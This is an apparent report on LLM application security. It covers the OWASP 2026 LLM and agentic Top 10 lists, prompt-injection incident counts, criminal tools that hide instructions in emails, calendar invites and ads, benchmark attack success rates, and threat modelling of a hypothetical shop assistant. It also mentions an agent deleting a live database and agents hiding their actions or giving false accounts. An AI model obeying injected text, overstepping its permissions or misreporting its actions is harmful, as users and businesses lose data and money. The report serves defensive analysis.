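The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of the most serious software risks, released a new top ten for applications built on language models in August 2026. OWASP (2026) describes the list as grounded in thousands of real incidents. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by a security testing firm, reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to classify. The incident data count for 25% of the ranking and practitioners' votes for the other 75%.

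Prompt injection came top. By incident counts alone it would not have made the list at all, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The weighting makes such a gap possible. Suppose each risk gets a score from 0 to 100 for votes, *V*, and another for incidents, *I*, and the ranking uses a simple weighted average:

score = 0.75*V* + 0.25*I*

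A risk with the maximum score from voters and zero for incidents scores 75 out of 100 overall. A risk with the maximum score for incidents would need more than 66.7 out of 100 from voters to overtake it. Incident data can therefore reorder risks that practitioners rate about equally, but can hardly displace one they rate far above the rest.

Many of these records also may not describe actual incidents, because vulnerability databases list flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them. EchoLeak has an entry, though it has no known victims. The databases would probably omit a case where a customer talks a chatbot into an 80% discount, because the customer has not found a flaw in a named product. Some injections may also be recorded under another category, since an attack that makes an assistant leak a customer's record is also a disclosure of sensitive information. A count of this kind can't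 support Citadelo's conclusion that criminals exploit prompt injection in working systems less and less often.

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", arguing that companies fight prompt injection so hard that "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". But the count would also be low if victims failed to detect successful attacks, or if criminals seldom tried. The invented figures below show how each explanation could produce the same public record.

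| Explanation | Attempts | Share that succeed | Successful attacks | Share of successes that reach the record | Recorded attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defences stop most attacks | 100,000 | 0.2% | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| Victims miss most attacks | 100,000 | 10% | 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
| Criminals seldom try | 2,000 | 10% | 200 | 50% | 100 |

The shop's response should depend on why the attack count is low. If defences are keeping it low, the shop should keep paying for them. If victims don't notice most attacks, it may already have lost data and should search its logs. If criminals seldom try, it has some time to prepare, though perhaps not much.

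### What criminals have tried so far

In July 2026 the security company Proofpoint reported that sellers on closed criminal forums were advertising tools for indirect prompt injection. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes tools that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing hidden instructions, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. Calendar invitations are useful to attackers because some mail systems add a meeting to the victim's calendar before the victim accepts it, so an assistant that summarises the day's meetings could read the instructions without the victim opening anything. Sellers also planned to put instructions in advertisements, which could then appear on web pages the attacker doesn't control.

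*Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) gives the same price and methods, and notes that Proofpoint had not established that the methods were widely used. Proofpoint's original research is more cautious. The company had not seen criminals use hidden text regularly or on a large scale, and it doubts that agents would even process one of the advertised PDF tricks. It suggests that criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people works so well. Advertisements are weak evidence in any case. Rapid7 says there is little independent verification of what GhostGPT, an older AI tool sold to criminals, can do.

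Some criminals have gone beyond advertising. Proofpoint cites a scam web page with hidden text meant to persuade AI ad-review systems to approve it. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes scripts found on its platform in March 2026 that contained text aimed at Cloudflare's AI-based detection. In both cases the criminals were trying to get a conventional scam or abusive program past AI checks. The websites in Zscaler's findings, which Mascellino reported, went further and were designed to make agents pay.

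Google looked for indirect prompt injections in a collection of 2 to 3 billion web pages crawled each month. Both Google and the security company Forcepoint found real examples, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Such a page may be online for years without an agent reading it, let alone obeying it.

The highest estimate comes from the security company Check Point. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) reports that Check Point's detections of indirect injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of all the prompts it observed. That is about a thousand times the rate of ten per million from the scan of web addresses, but the two figures count different things, since a prompt to an agent may include several emails and web pages. False alarms could also inflate Check Point's figure, because a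 detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts would report 1% even if there were no attacks. However, false alarms alone don't easily explain a fivefold rise, unless Check Point changed its detector or began to observe different customers.

Better data could decide between the three explanations. Researchers could set up decoy agents with weak defences, working mailboxes and invented customer records. If criminals seldom try these attacks, most decoys would go untouched. If criminals attacked the decoys constantly while well-protected companies lost little, OWASP's explanation would look much stronger. To find out how many successful attacks victims miss, companies could search old prompts and tool calls for injections. They would need to publish the number of conversations searched as well as the number of attacks found, so that others could calculate a rate.

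For now, the rarity of attacks seems to explain more of the low number of reports than OWASP allows. In recent tests, attacks still succeed at least a third of the time against some widely available models. If criminals were attacking on a large scale, many companies that use those models should be reporting attacks, unless nearly all of them are failing to notice. The advertised tools suggest that attacks may become more common.

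### FrontierBreach

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark published in November 2026, tests agents on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor took the tasks from GDPval, an existing benchmark of professional work, and used software to insert attacks based on ones its researchers had found in real products. It ran each case five times, with every model at medium effort. The attacks succeeded 34.9% of the time across the original 21 models.

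That average says little about any particular product, because the models differ so widely.

| Model | Attack success rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | ±6.6 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 points |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 points |

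The published rates for the 22 models now listed average 33.4%. The average is 34.9% only if Gemini 4 Carbon, the most resistant model, is excluded. Newer models are often safer, as the two versions of Grok suggest, but Kimi became easier to attack between K3 and K3.1 Pro. *INFUSE* (2026), which tested 19 models in 41,824 runs, likewise found that greater capability alone does not make a model robust.

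The ranking of the best models is uncertain because their margins of error overlap. Those margins may also be too narrow. The published rates are all consistent with 210 results per model, which could be 42 cases run five times each, and the margins are close to what 210 independent results would give. But five runs of the same case tend to turn out alike, so they provide less information than five different cases would.

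The attackers' objectives in FrontierBreach include stealing data, planting ransomware and making unauthorised changes to systems. Claude Fable 5.2's overall attack success rate of 10.0% combines these objectives, so it does not mean that one in ten ransomware attacks would succeed against a company that uses the model. The rate also depends on what the agent can do, and the shop's support assistant can't run programs.

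PromptArmor sells security services, so it benefits when companies worry about their agents. It also presents FrontierBreach's high success rates as an advantage over other benchmarks, which it says rely on outdated attacks. Those rates are a good reason to use FrontierBreach as a stress test, but they don't justify treating 34.9% as the chance that an ordinary hostile email will work.

### Why the figures differ

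The measured success rate can depend heavily on which attacks are used. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which people made 1.8 million attacks on 22 models. A little over 60,000 succeeded, or about 3.3%. The researchers then used the results to build a benchmark on which the success rate was close to 100%. Someone could therefore cite the same paper to argue that agents are fairly safe or that they are defenceless.

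Most published success rates come from tests with a fixed set of attacks, according to *AutoPI*. These results often don't hold when attackers adapt, as happened with the twelve published defences mentioned earlier.

The success rate also depends on what counts as a success. The later competition that Dziemian and colleagues described counted an attack only if the agent also concealed it from the user. Dziemian (2026) writes that Britain's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, helped design the competition. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or 3.2%. Without the concealment requirement, more of those attempts would have counted as successes.

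Taktile (2026), which makes software for financial decisions, tested how well 16 models resisted attacks during underwriting, which means deciding whether to lend to or insure someone. OpenAI's GPT models resisted 99.6% of the attacks on average, and Google's Gemini models 85.3%. Taktile concluded that a model's developer predicts its vulnerability better than its size or generation does. In FrontierBreach, by contrast, newer Gemini models took the top two places, and there was a large gap between OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, against which 33.3% of attacks succeeded. Cohen and Simon Segal (2026), in *ENT-IPI Bench*, tested eight models in 147 workplace scenarios and found that every leading model failed in most of them. All three tests come from companies with products to sell. Taktile sells a defence that marks untrusted text, and Cohen and Simon Segal's company, Alice, also sells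 AI security.

Developers' own figures are no easier to compare. Many publish a system card, a document about a new model's abilities and risks. VentureBeat contrasts two such figures. One is a score for resisting known attacks through a single kind of input, and the other is the success rate per attempt of an attacker that adapted in real time across 129 browser environments. A 3% failure rate would be good in the first test and much more impressive in the second. Google gave no number for Gemini 3. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 included benchmark scores but did not show how the rates changed with repeated attempts, according to VentureBeat's comparison. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The failure rate for indirect injections, 2.87%, is the relevant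 one for an agent that reads strangers' text.

Even independent tests can compare models unfairly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains how the security company Gray Swan tests models with Shade, an automated attacker. Gray Swan collected 85 recordings of agents at work, then replayed each one on the model under test from the point where hostile text could enter. It had trained Shade against Claude models, so the attacker may be less effective against others. A replayed recording can also confuse a model that would have approached the task differently from the start. The report therefore advises caution in comparing models.

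Changing one condition at a time is more informative. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) sets out a method for doing this, based on a study of 14 models, in which the attack also adapts to its target. A smaller experiment, *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), shows how much a single condition can matter. It used 20 scenarios and GPT-4o-mini, a much older model. The attack worked 60% of the time when the hostile text appeared at the agent's first step, but never when it appeared at the fourth or fifth.

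The experiment also varied the maximum number of turns the agent could take. Attacks succeeded 10% of the time with a limit of three turns and 65% of the time with a limit of five or seven. Someone comparing a three-turn test of one product with a five-turn test of another might attribute to the model a difference caused by the turn limit. Both parts of the experiment tested five turns with hostile text at the first step, and the success rate was 60% in one and 65% in the other. With 20 scenarios, that is a difference of one success, so small differences in such tests mean very little.

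The shop's assistant finishes most complaints in four passes, and the hostile text is usually in the email it reads first, so a test in which an agent reads forty documents before it reaches the attack would be a poor guide to the assistant's safety. The shop could learn more by running a few hundred attacks on a copy of its own application with invented customers and no real money.

### Twenty attempts

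Even a low success rate matters if an attacker can keep trying. If *n* independent attacks each succeed with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the same formula used earlier for extracting memorised text.

| Success rate per attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
| 2.4% (Gemini 4 Carbon) | 11% | 38% | 91% |
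| 10% (Claude Fable 5.2) | 41% | 88% | over 99.9% |

An attacker can easily send twenty emails. To keep the chance that at least one succeeds below 1%, the shop would need a model that fails no more than about once in 2,000 attempts, which is far better than any result in FrontierBreach.

Attempts are independent if the outcome of one does not change the chance of the next, and often they are not. If FrontierBreach did run 42 cases five times each, Gemini 4 Carbon's 2.4% would be five successes in 210 runs. The same rate could come from five different cases that each worked once, in which case repeating an attack would help the attacker. It could also come from a single case that worked all five times, and an attacker who chose one of the other 41 might never succeed, however often they sent the same email.

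The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a success rate of 33.6% after ten attempts in Gray Swan's tests, described earlier, close to the 38% the formula predicts. After a hundred attempts, the success rate was far below the formula's prediction. The formula is therefore a fair guide to the first few attempts, but it greatly overestimates the success rate over a long series because some attacks that fail early keep failing.

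Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection of successful attacks can be mostly one attack repeated, and reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A company that has withstood many versions of one attack has learned little about whether it can withstand a different one.

An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts. If the shop's assistant explains why it refused a refund, the attacker can answer the objection in the next email. The shop should keep its refusals brief and pass the conversation to an employee after two or three suspicious requests. Involving an employee also reduces *n*, though the attacker can start again from a new address.

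The outcomes of attacks on different companies can also be linked. Suppose twenty shops use the same model with the same settings, and an attacker sends each of them one email with a 2.4% chance of success. If the outcomes are independent, there is a 38% chance that at least one shop loses money. If the email works either on every copy of the model or on none, that chance falls to 2.4%, but all twenty shops lose money if it works. The expected number of victims is 0.48 in both cases.

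## What do the OWASP lists add to standard threat modelling?

A company can test how well its assistant resists an attack only if somebody has thought of the attack. Threat modelling is the usual way to anticipate attacks. It produces a threat model, a structured account of what a system must protect, who might attack it, how, and what the company will do about it. The method is older than today's language models and works for any software. OWASP's narrower lists describe how particular kinds of application tend to go wrong, so that a team that has never seen a prompt injection knows to look for one.

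### Six questions about a diagram

Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* describes the standard procedure. A team writes down what the system is for and which assets it holds, then draws a data flow diagram. The basic diagram shows external entities (people and outside systems), processes, data stores, and the data flows that connect them. Dashed lines mark the trust boundaries. Microsoft suggests setting aside at least two hours and spending the first on agreeing how the system works.

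Before the shop had an assistant, its employees issued refunds through a web page. In a threat model of that page, the employee and the payment company are external entities, the program on the web server is a process, and the order database is a data store. The most important trust boundary lies between the employee's browser and the server. The team checks these elements against STRIDE, six threats whose initials spell the name. Microsoft (2007) published a chart that pairs each threat with the property it violates, and said its engineers did better with this structure than by brainstorming alone.

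| Threat | Property it violates | Question about the refund page |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Can a stranger log in as an employee? |
| Tampering | Integrity | Can someone change the amount on its way to the server? |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Can an employee deny having issued a refund? |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Can someone read orders that are none of their business? |
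| Denial of service | Availability | Can someone overload the page so that no refunds go out? |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Can a warehouse packer's account issue refunds? |

Microsoft recommends STRIDE for beginners, who might otherwise forget a whole class of threat, but warns that it is no substitute for thinking like an attacker.

Now suppose the assistant issues the refunds. On the diagram, a new process replaces the employee, and an arrow carries customers' emails into it. The six questions still apply, but a team that thinks of emails only as data could answer all six, find no threat, and miss an email that persuades the assistant to issue a refund. The customer writes under her own name, alters no records and doesn't log in to anything, and the assistant has permission to issue refunds. A team that knows models can follow instructions in the text they read would call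 this elevation of privilege, because the customer gets to use a permission she doesn't have. STRIDE therefore has a category for the result, but a newcomer wouldn't learn from that category that the email is a threat.

*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) documents this gap at a small German company, whose system reads customers' emails and PDF attachments with the help of language models and writes market reports. The researchers applied three threat-modelling methods designed for AI and compared the results with OWASP's 2025 list for language models. One category, on document search, did not apply. The method based on STRIDE covered three of the other nine, and the other two methods each covered four. The difference was prompt injection, which the STRIDE-based method missed even though the system reads emails from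 outside the company. None of the methods identified supply-chain risks, unsafe handling of the model's output, or excessive permissions.

The comparison is a little unfair to STRIDE. The researchers scored the methods against OWASP's list, so no method could get credit for a threat that OWASP had left out. They did credit the STRIDE-based method with data poisoning, which it did not name, because tampering covers it. A more lenient scorer might also have counted prompt injection as tampering or elevation of privilege. But the developers' reactions suggest that naming a threat matters. One of the seven who read the results wrote that "Prompt injection was a real eye-opener."

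Some people at Microsoft think AI calls for bigger changes to threat modelling. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* points out that the same input can produce different outputs, so a team has to consider a range of behaviour. It advises ranking threats by impact alone, because something that happens once in a million interactions can happen thousands of times a day in a worldwide product. That advice suits Microsoft, but at 300 emails a day the shop would see a one-in-a-million event about once every nine years, so it can reasonably take likelihood into account. Microsoft's own general guidance on threat modelling recommends partial defences and tells teams to plan for some of them to fail, which contradicts the article's claim that traditional threat modelling assumes engineers can remove every risk.

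### The web list

OWASP has published lists of the worst web application risks for more than two decades. The eighth edition of *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks*, dated 2025, draws on tests of more than 2.8 million applications. OWASP counted how many of them had a given weakness at least once. Most of the categories have already come up in this report, because so many of the attacks on AI applications relied on ordinary flaws.

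| Rank | Web risk (2025) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Broken access control | A customer changes a number in a web address and sees someone else's order |
| 2 | Security misconfiguration | The file store that JadePuffer's agent opened with a default password |
| 3 | Software supply chain failures | The altered Cline package |
| 4 | Cryptographic failures | A shop stores card numbers without encrypting them |
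| 5 | Injection | SQL typed into the surname field |
| 6 | Insecure design | A password reset that never checks who owns the account |
| 7 | Authentication failures | The Langflow function that required no login |
| 8 | Software or data integrity failures | A program loads a file without checking that it is genuine |
| 9 | Security logging and alerting failures | A theft leaves a record, but nobody receives a warning |
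| 10 | Mishandling of exceptional conditions | The fraud check times out and the payment goes through anyway |

Each category groups between 5 and 40 entries from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's much longer dictionary of software flaws. A developer can therefore start with "injection" and then find the specific mistake that applies to their programming language.

### The list for language models

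OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications covers software that contains a language model. The third column below gives the nearest category on the web list or in STRIDE, and these matches are approximate.

| Rank in 2026 (2025) | Risk and plain meaning | Nearest older category | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1) | Prompt injection: text makes the model follow an attacker's instructions | Injection | No formal grammar separates commands from data |
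| 2 (2) | Sensitive information disclosure: the application reveals data to someone who should not have it | Broken access control; information disclosure | The model may reword the data or recall it from training |
| 3 (6) | Excessive agency: the model has more tools, permissions or freedom than its job needs | Broken access control; elevation of privilege | A stranger's text can put a spare permission to use |
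| 4 (3) | Supply chain: a model, dataset or other component from outside is unsafe | Software supply chain failures | Nobody can read a model's parameters to check what it will do |
| 5 (4) | Data and model poisoning: someone corrupts the training data or the model | Integrity failures; tampering | A few examples can alter behaviour on unrelated requests |
| 6 (10) | Unbounded consumption: someone exhausts the service, runs up its bill or copies the model by questioning it | Denial of service | One cheap message can cause expensive work |
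| 7 (9) | Misinformation: a false but credible output leads to a bad decision or action | None | It needs no attacker |
| 8 (7) | Hidden context exposure: users learn instructions, tool descriptions or policies meant only for the model | Information disclosure | The secret is part of the text the model answers from |
| 9 (8) | Vector and embedding weaknesses: flaws in document search let someone plant or read passages | Broken access control; tampering | Similarity of meaning takes no account of ownership |
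| 10 (5) | Improper output handling: other software trusts what the model writes | Injection | The hostile code or link comes from the company's own model |

The entries in the right-hand column vary widely in importance. Supply chain risk is a familiar problem with some unfamiliar components. Prompt injection shares a name with traditional injection attacks, but the usual fix for those attacks isn't available for it. Misinformation has no real counterpart on the web list.

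Excessive agency rose from sixth to third because companies have moved from chatbots that only write text to agents that use tools. Citadelo gives the example of an assistant that summarises email but can also send it. The assistant doesn't need the sending tool, and an injected instruction could make it email anything to anyone. The shop's assistant does need to send email, but the category still applies to it. The shop should ask whether the assistant needs to write to any address, or only to the customer whose complaint it is answering.

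Unbounded consumption made the biggest climb, from tenth to sixth. According to Invicti, a web security company, OWASP now treats it mainly as a cost problem, in which an attacker spends almost nothing and the victim pays for a lot of computing. Models that reason at length before answering make this worse. Limiting the number of requests does little against a single email that sends the assistant through 50 passes, so OWASP also recommends limits on tokens and spending.

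Improper output handling fell furthest, from fifth to tenth, even though OWASP widened its scope. The category now includes programs that automatically fetch images mentioned in a model's output, and terminals that execute control codes in it. Invicti attributes the fall to other risks becoming more urgent. A weakness of any ranking is that a risk can drop five places without becoming less dangerous. EchoLeak used an automatically fetched image to send data out of Copilot, and a team that stopped after the top five categories would miss this risk.

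OWASP also broadened the name of one category from "system prompt leakage" to "hidden context exposure", since a model's context window holds far more than the system prompt. According to SC Media, OWASP advises assuming that users can discover all of this material, keeping passwords out of it, and never relying on it alone to decide who may do what. The shop can follow this advice easily. No serious harm results if a customer reads the returns policy or learns that the assistant can refund up to $200, provided the refund function enforces the limit.

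### The list for agents

In December 2025, OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications. According to Invicti, the LLM list covers the model as a component of an application, and the agentic list covers it as an actor with tools, memory and effects on other systems. The shop's assistant fits both descriptions, so its developers need both lists. The categories below come from *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025), led by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario.

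| Rank | Agentic risk | Plain meaning | Nearest STRIDE threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent goal hijack | An attacker changes what the agent is trying to do | Elevation of privilege, loosely |
| 2 | Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool to do harm | Depends on the tool |
| 3 | Identity and privilege abuse | Leaked or overly broad credentials let the agent exceed its role | Spoofing; elevation of privilege |
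| 4 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A tool or agent that it connects to while running is malicious | Tampering |
| 5 | Unexpected code execution | Text leads the agent to run an attacker's program | Elevation of privilege |
| 6 | Memory and context poisoning | Planted text influences the agent long afterwards | Tampering |
| 7 | Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges or alters messages between agents | Spoofing; tampering |
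| 8 | Cascading failures | One agent's error spreads through others and grows | None |
| 9 | Human-agent trust exploitation | A polished explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful | None |
| 10 | Rogue agents | An agent acts against its purpose, perhaps concealing it | None |

The last three do not fit naturally into STRIDE. Suppose the shop's assistant misreads a supplier's notice and records that a lamp has been discontinued. An ordering agent then cancels the next delivery, and a third agent emails everyone who was waiting for one. The shop loses sales through a cascade of errors, but nobody has impersonated anyone, and the mistaken record is not tampering, which Microsoft defines as malicious modification.

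Human-agent trust exploitation is hard to place for a different reason. If the assistant recommends a $900 refund and gives a fluent, false account of why the customer deserves it, the manager who approves the refund has the authority to do so, and every login and permission is in order. STRIDE's elevation of privilege doesn't fit a rogue agent either, because that category starts with an unprivileged user, and the agent had its privileges from the start. OWASP's example of a rogue agent is one from the coding platform Replit that deleted a customer's live database in 2025.

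In *ASTRIDE*, Bandara, Hass and colleagues (2025) add an A to STRIDE for attacks specific to AI agents, including prompt injection, context poisoning and unsafe use of tools. They also trained models on about 1,200 automatically generated examples to find all seven kinds of threat in a diagram. Such diagrams are tidier than most companies' real ones, so results on them are weak evidence that the program would work well in practice. The new letter is a useful reminder, but each of the other six corresponds to a property that the system should have, such as integrity, whereas A only names the technology, so a team still needs somebody to say which attacks to consider.

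*LLM in the Middle* (2025) keeps STRIDE's six original categories, reinterprets each for language models and links the threats to OWASP's categories where possible. It also scores severity separately for each scenario. For example, an attack that wastes the victim's tokens scores higher in an application that anyone can use than in one where the attacker first needs a privileged account. This approach seems better because the team keeps a method it already knows and takes the knowledge about AI from the list. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) argues that STRIDE cannot describe an agent's reasoning or any behaviour that nobody designed. That objection is fair for cascading failures and rogue agents, but it matters less for theft and fraud, where the shop can examine what each tool call would do without modelling the agent's reasoning.

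The agentic list also gives developers a design rule called "least agency", which Aikido, another security company, explains as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. Least privilege would limit which orders the shop's assistant can refund, and least agency would also limit how many refunds it can issue before it has to ask someone.

### ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy and MAESTRO

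Other well-known frameworks serve different purposes. MITRE's ATLAS catalogues the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems, which makes it useful for planning a realistic test or describing an incident step by step. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) notes that OWASP's LLM list is not meant to classify attackers' methods this way. NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning gives researchers and regulators common names for attacks on models, grouped by what the attacker wants, knows and can do. It covers image classifiers and other predictive models as well as language models.

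MAESTRO, a threat-modelling method published through the Cloud Security Alliance, comes closer to being an alternative to STRIDE. It divides a system of agents into seven layers, from the underlying model up to the other agents the system interacts with, and the team looks for threats within each layer and between layers. This is probably too much structure for a single support assistant, but it makes more sense for a company with dozens of agents that depend on one another.

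### EchoLeak on the current lists

EchoLeak is a fair test of what the AI lists add because the attack combined prompt injection with ordinary web flaws. Reddy and Gujral matched each step to the 2023 edition of the LLM list, the 2021 edition of the web list, and NIST's catalogue of security controls for US government systems. The table updates their mapping to the current editions of the two OWASP lists and keeps the NIST controls they chose.

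| Step | LLM list, 2026 | Web list, 2025 | NIST controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email gets past the classifier | Prompt injection (1) | Injection (5) | Input validation, spam protection, monitoring |
| Copilot retrieves it alongside internal files | Excessive agency (3); vector and embedding weaknesses (9) | Broken access control (1); insecure design (6) | Least privilege |
| The model puts data in an outside link | Improper output handling (10) | Injection (5); insecure design (6) | Information flow enforcement, boundary protection, monitoring |
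| The link becomes an image that loads by itself | Sensitive information disclosure (2); improper output handling (10) | Broken access control (1), or none | The same three |
| A Teams service forwards the request | Improper output handling (10); sensitive information disclosure (2) | Broken access control (1); insecure design (6) | The same three |
| The answer leaves out the email | Misinformation (7); improper output handling (10) | Logging and alerting failures (9) | Audit records and their review |

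Most of the update is renumbering, but some of it requires judgement. The 2023 category for the last step, "overreliance", no longer exists, and its nearest successor is misinformation. The second step now also falls under vector and embedding weaknesses, because the researchers wrote the email to match as many searches as possible. The fourth step now also falls under improper output handling, because OWASP has added automatic image loading to that category.

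The AI list helps most with the first two steps. A reviewer using the web list's injection category will look for places where outside text reaches a database, a browser or a command shell. The email reached none of these when it entered Copilot. A reviewer checking access control would find that the employee may read both the email and the internal files. Only somebody who knows about prompt injection would ask what happens when the email contains instructions for the model about what to do with the files.

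Excessive agency is an awkward label for the second step, though, because Copilot used only the access that its job required. The problem was that an outsider's text could direct that access. NIST's "information flow enforcement" better describes the missing safeguard, which is a rule about which information may influence or reach which destination. This control was in NIST's catalogue long before Copilot was built, and Reddy and Gujral apply it only to the later steps.

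The web list is more useful for the later steps. "Sensitive information disclosure" describes what the victim loses when the Teams service forwards the request, but does not identify the flaw. Web security engineers know the flaw as server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a company's server to fetch an address the attacker chooses, and they fix it by restricting the addresses that the server will fetch. It had its own category in the 2021 edition. OWASP has since folded it into broken access control, which now contains 40 weaknesses, so a reviewer who reads only the ten headings is now less likely to think of it.

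OWASP's categories and the older names for software flaws also serve different purposes in cases well beyond EchoLeak. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined 100 published security advisories for open-source software that uses language models, and matched OWASP's LLM categories to entries in the CWE dictionary. Supply chain was the broadest category, with 44 advisories. The most common flaws under that label were operating-system command injection, with nine cases, and a missing login check, with six. The shop can take "supply chain" as a warning to be careful about which components it installs, but a component's maintainer needs the older name because it identifies the mistake in the code.

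Matching an attack to a list afterwards is also much easier than predicting it. Microsoft had already defended Copilot against prompt injection before Aim's researchers wrote their email, so it had little need of an OWASP list to learn that such attacks exist. It lacked someone to test the gaps between its defences. A list would be much more useful to the seven developers in the study by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, who could learn about prompt injection from it for the first time.

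### Criticisms

The categories overlap, as the EchoLeak table shows by listing several entries per step. OWASP acknowledges this about its web list, saying "it's basically impossible to create ten categories without some level of overlap". Overlap does little harm to a team looking for threats, since finding the same problem under two categories takes only a few extra minutes. It matters more for counting incidents, because filing an incident under a different category can change the ranks.

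Such decisions may differ widely for misinformation. OWASP's incident data placed it near the top, according to Invicti, yet it does not appear in any of the 100 advisories in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*. If only 5% of the underlying advisories had concerned misinformation, a random sample of 100 would have about a 0.6% chance of containing none (0.95¹⁰⁰). The two collections cover different software, which may explain part of the gap, but the people or programs that sorted them probably also applied different rules.

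A related complaint is that the LLM list mixes causes with effects. OWASP says it built its web list around root causes where it could, and gives "Sensitive Data Exposure" and "Denial of Service" as examples of symptoms. Sensitive information disclosure and unbounded consumption, both on its LLM list, closely resemble these symptoms. In *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release*, the blogger rharang thought the disclosure category muddled several issues. He would also have renamed excessive agency "Failure to Implement Least Privilege", which names the developer's mistake and would be clearer to anyone with a security background.

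It still makes sense to list the effects of prompt injection under separate headings. Fixing the root cause is the right aim when engineers know how, as they do with SQL injection, but nobody can yet do this for prompt injection. OWASP's document, as quoted by Invicti, advises readers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." Developers instead have to consider what an attacker could obtain if the model obeys, and limit those effects one by one.

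rharang also doubts that misinformation belongs on a list of security risks. OWASP's answer is that a wrong output now often sets off an action, such as a tool call, and no longer just misleads a reader. Both have a point. A chatbot that invents a bereavement fare is unreliable, and calling that a security flaw stretches the word. But when an attacker plants a false record so that the shop's assistant approves a refund, the error is plainly a security matter. The shop can guard against both in the same way, by having ordinary code check the order before any money moves.

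OWASP used data to choose eight of the ten categories on its web list, but practitioners' votes account for three-quarters of its LLM ranking. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) finds only weak agreement between the two kinds of evidence. OWASP defends using surveys for the web list by saying that data describes the past, since testers can take years to develop a reliable way to look for a new weakness across many applications. This argument is even stronger for language models, which change faster than websites. But people tend to vote for the risks they have read most about, and prompt injection is by far the most famous. The analysis is published with its data, so critics can rerun the calculations and dispute the labels.

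The order of the risks in an OWASP list matters less than the argument about it suggests. It may help an industry body decide which training course to write first. But a company should rank the risks itself, because it knows things about its application that the people who voted on the list did not. A company that doesn't train models can move data and model poisoning well down its list, as long as it remembers that somebody could still plant text in its document store.

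Security companies are heavily involved in the OWASP lists. OWASP (2026) announced four new sponsors alongside the LLM list, including F5 and WitnessAI, and published endorsements from firms such as PromptArmor and Zenity. It also runs a directory of AI security products. Keren Katz, one of the leaders of the agentic list, works for the security company Tenable (OWASP, 2025). Such firms benefit when more risks are named and customers worry about them, so buyers who see a product advertised as covering the OWASP Top 10 should remember that security companies helped write the list.

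The same release mentions reviewers from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute, which is some evidence that the list doesn't merely serve its sponsors. The advice itself is better evidence. For excessive agency, OWASP mainly recommends giving the model fewer tools, reducing what each tool can do and narrowing its permissions, and a company can do all of that without buying a detector or any other product.

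The last complaint is mainly about the lists' users, who may tick off ten headings and consider their application safe. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* calls threat modelling "an ongoing engineering mindset rather than a one-time checklist", and an application does change whenever somebody connects a new tool. But a mindset is hard to turn into scheduled work. When Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues asked the seven developers what would get them to adopt such methods, they wanted checklists, templates, a short training session and a link to the software where they already tracked their work. A checklist that a team uses every month will probably find more problems than a thorough method that it tries once and abandons.

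A checklist entry for prompt injection is more useful if it identifies which arrows on the diagram carry untrusted text, and what the model could do if it obeyed that text, than if it only records that a filter exists. Some threats will still be missing, because they depend on facts about the business that OWASP can't know. For example, the shop's assistant can refund up to $200, and nothing stops a customer from asking for $199 on each of ten orders.

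## What does a threat model of one AI application look like?

The shop can find the threat of the ten $199 refunds only by examining its own assistant. A threat model of the assistant would fit on a few pages. The figures for the shop in this section are illustrative. The shop has 20,000 customers and receives 300 emails a day, and its model follows the instructions in 5% of hostile emails.

### Assets and data flows

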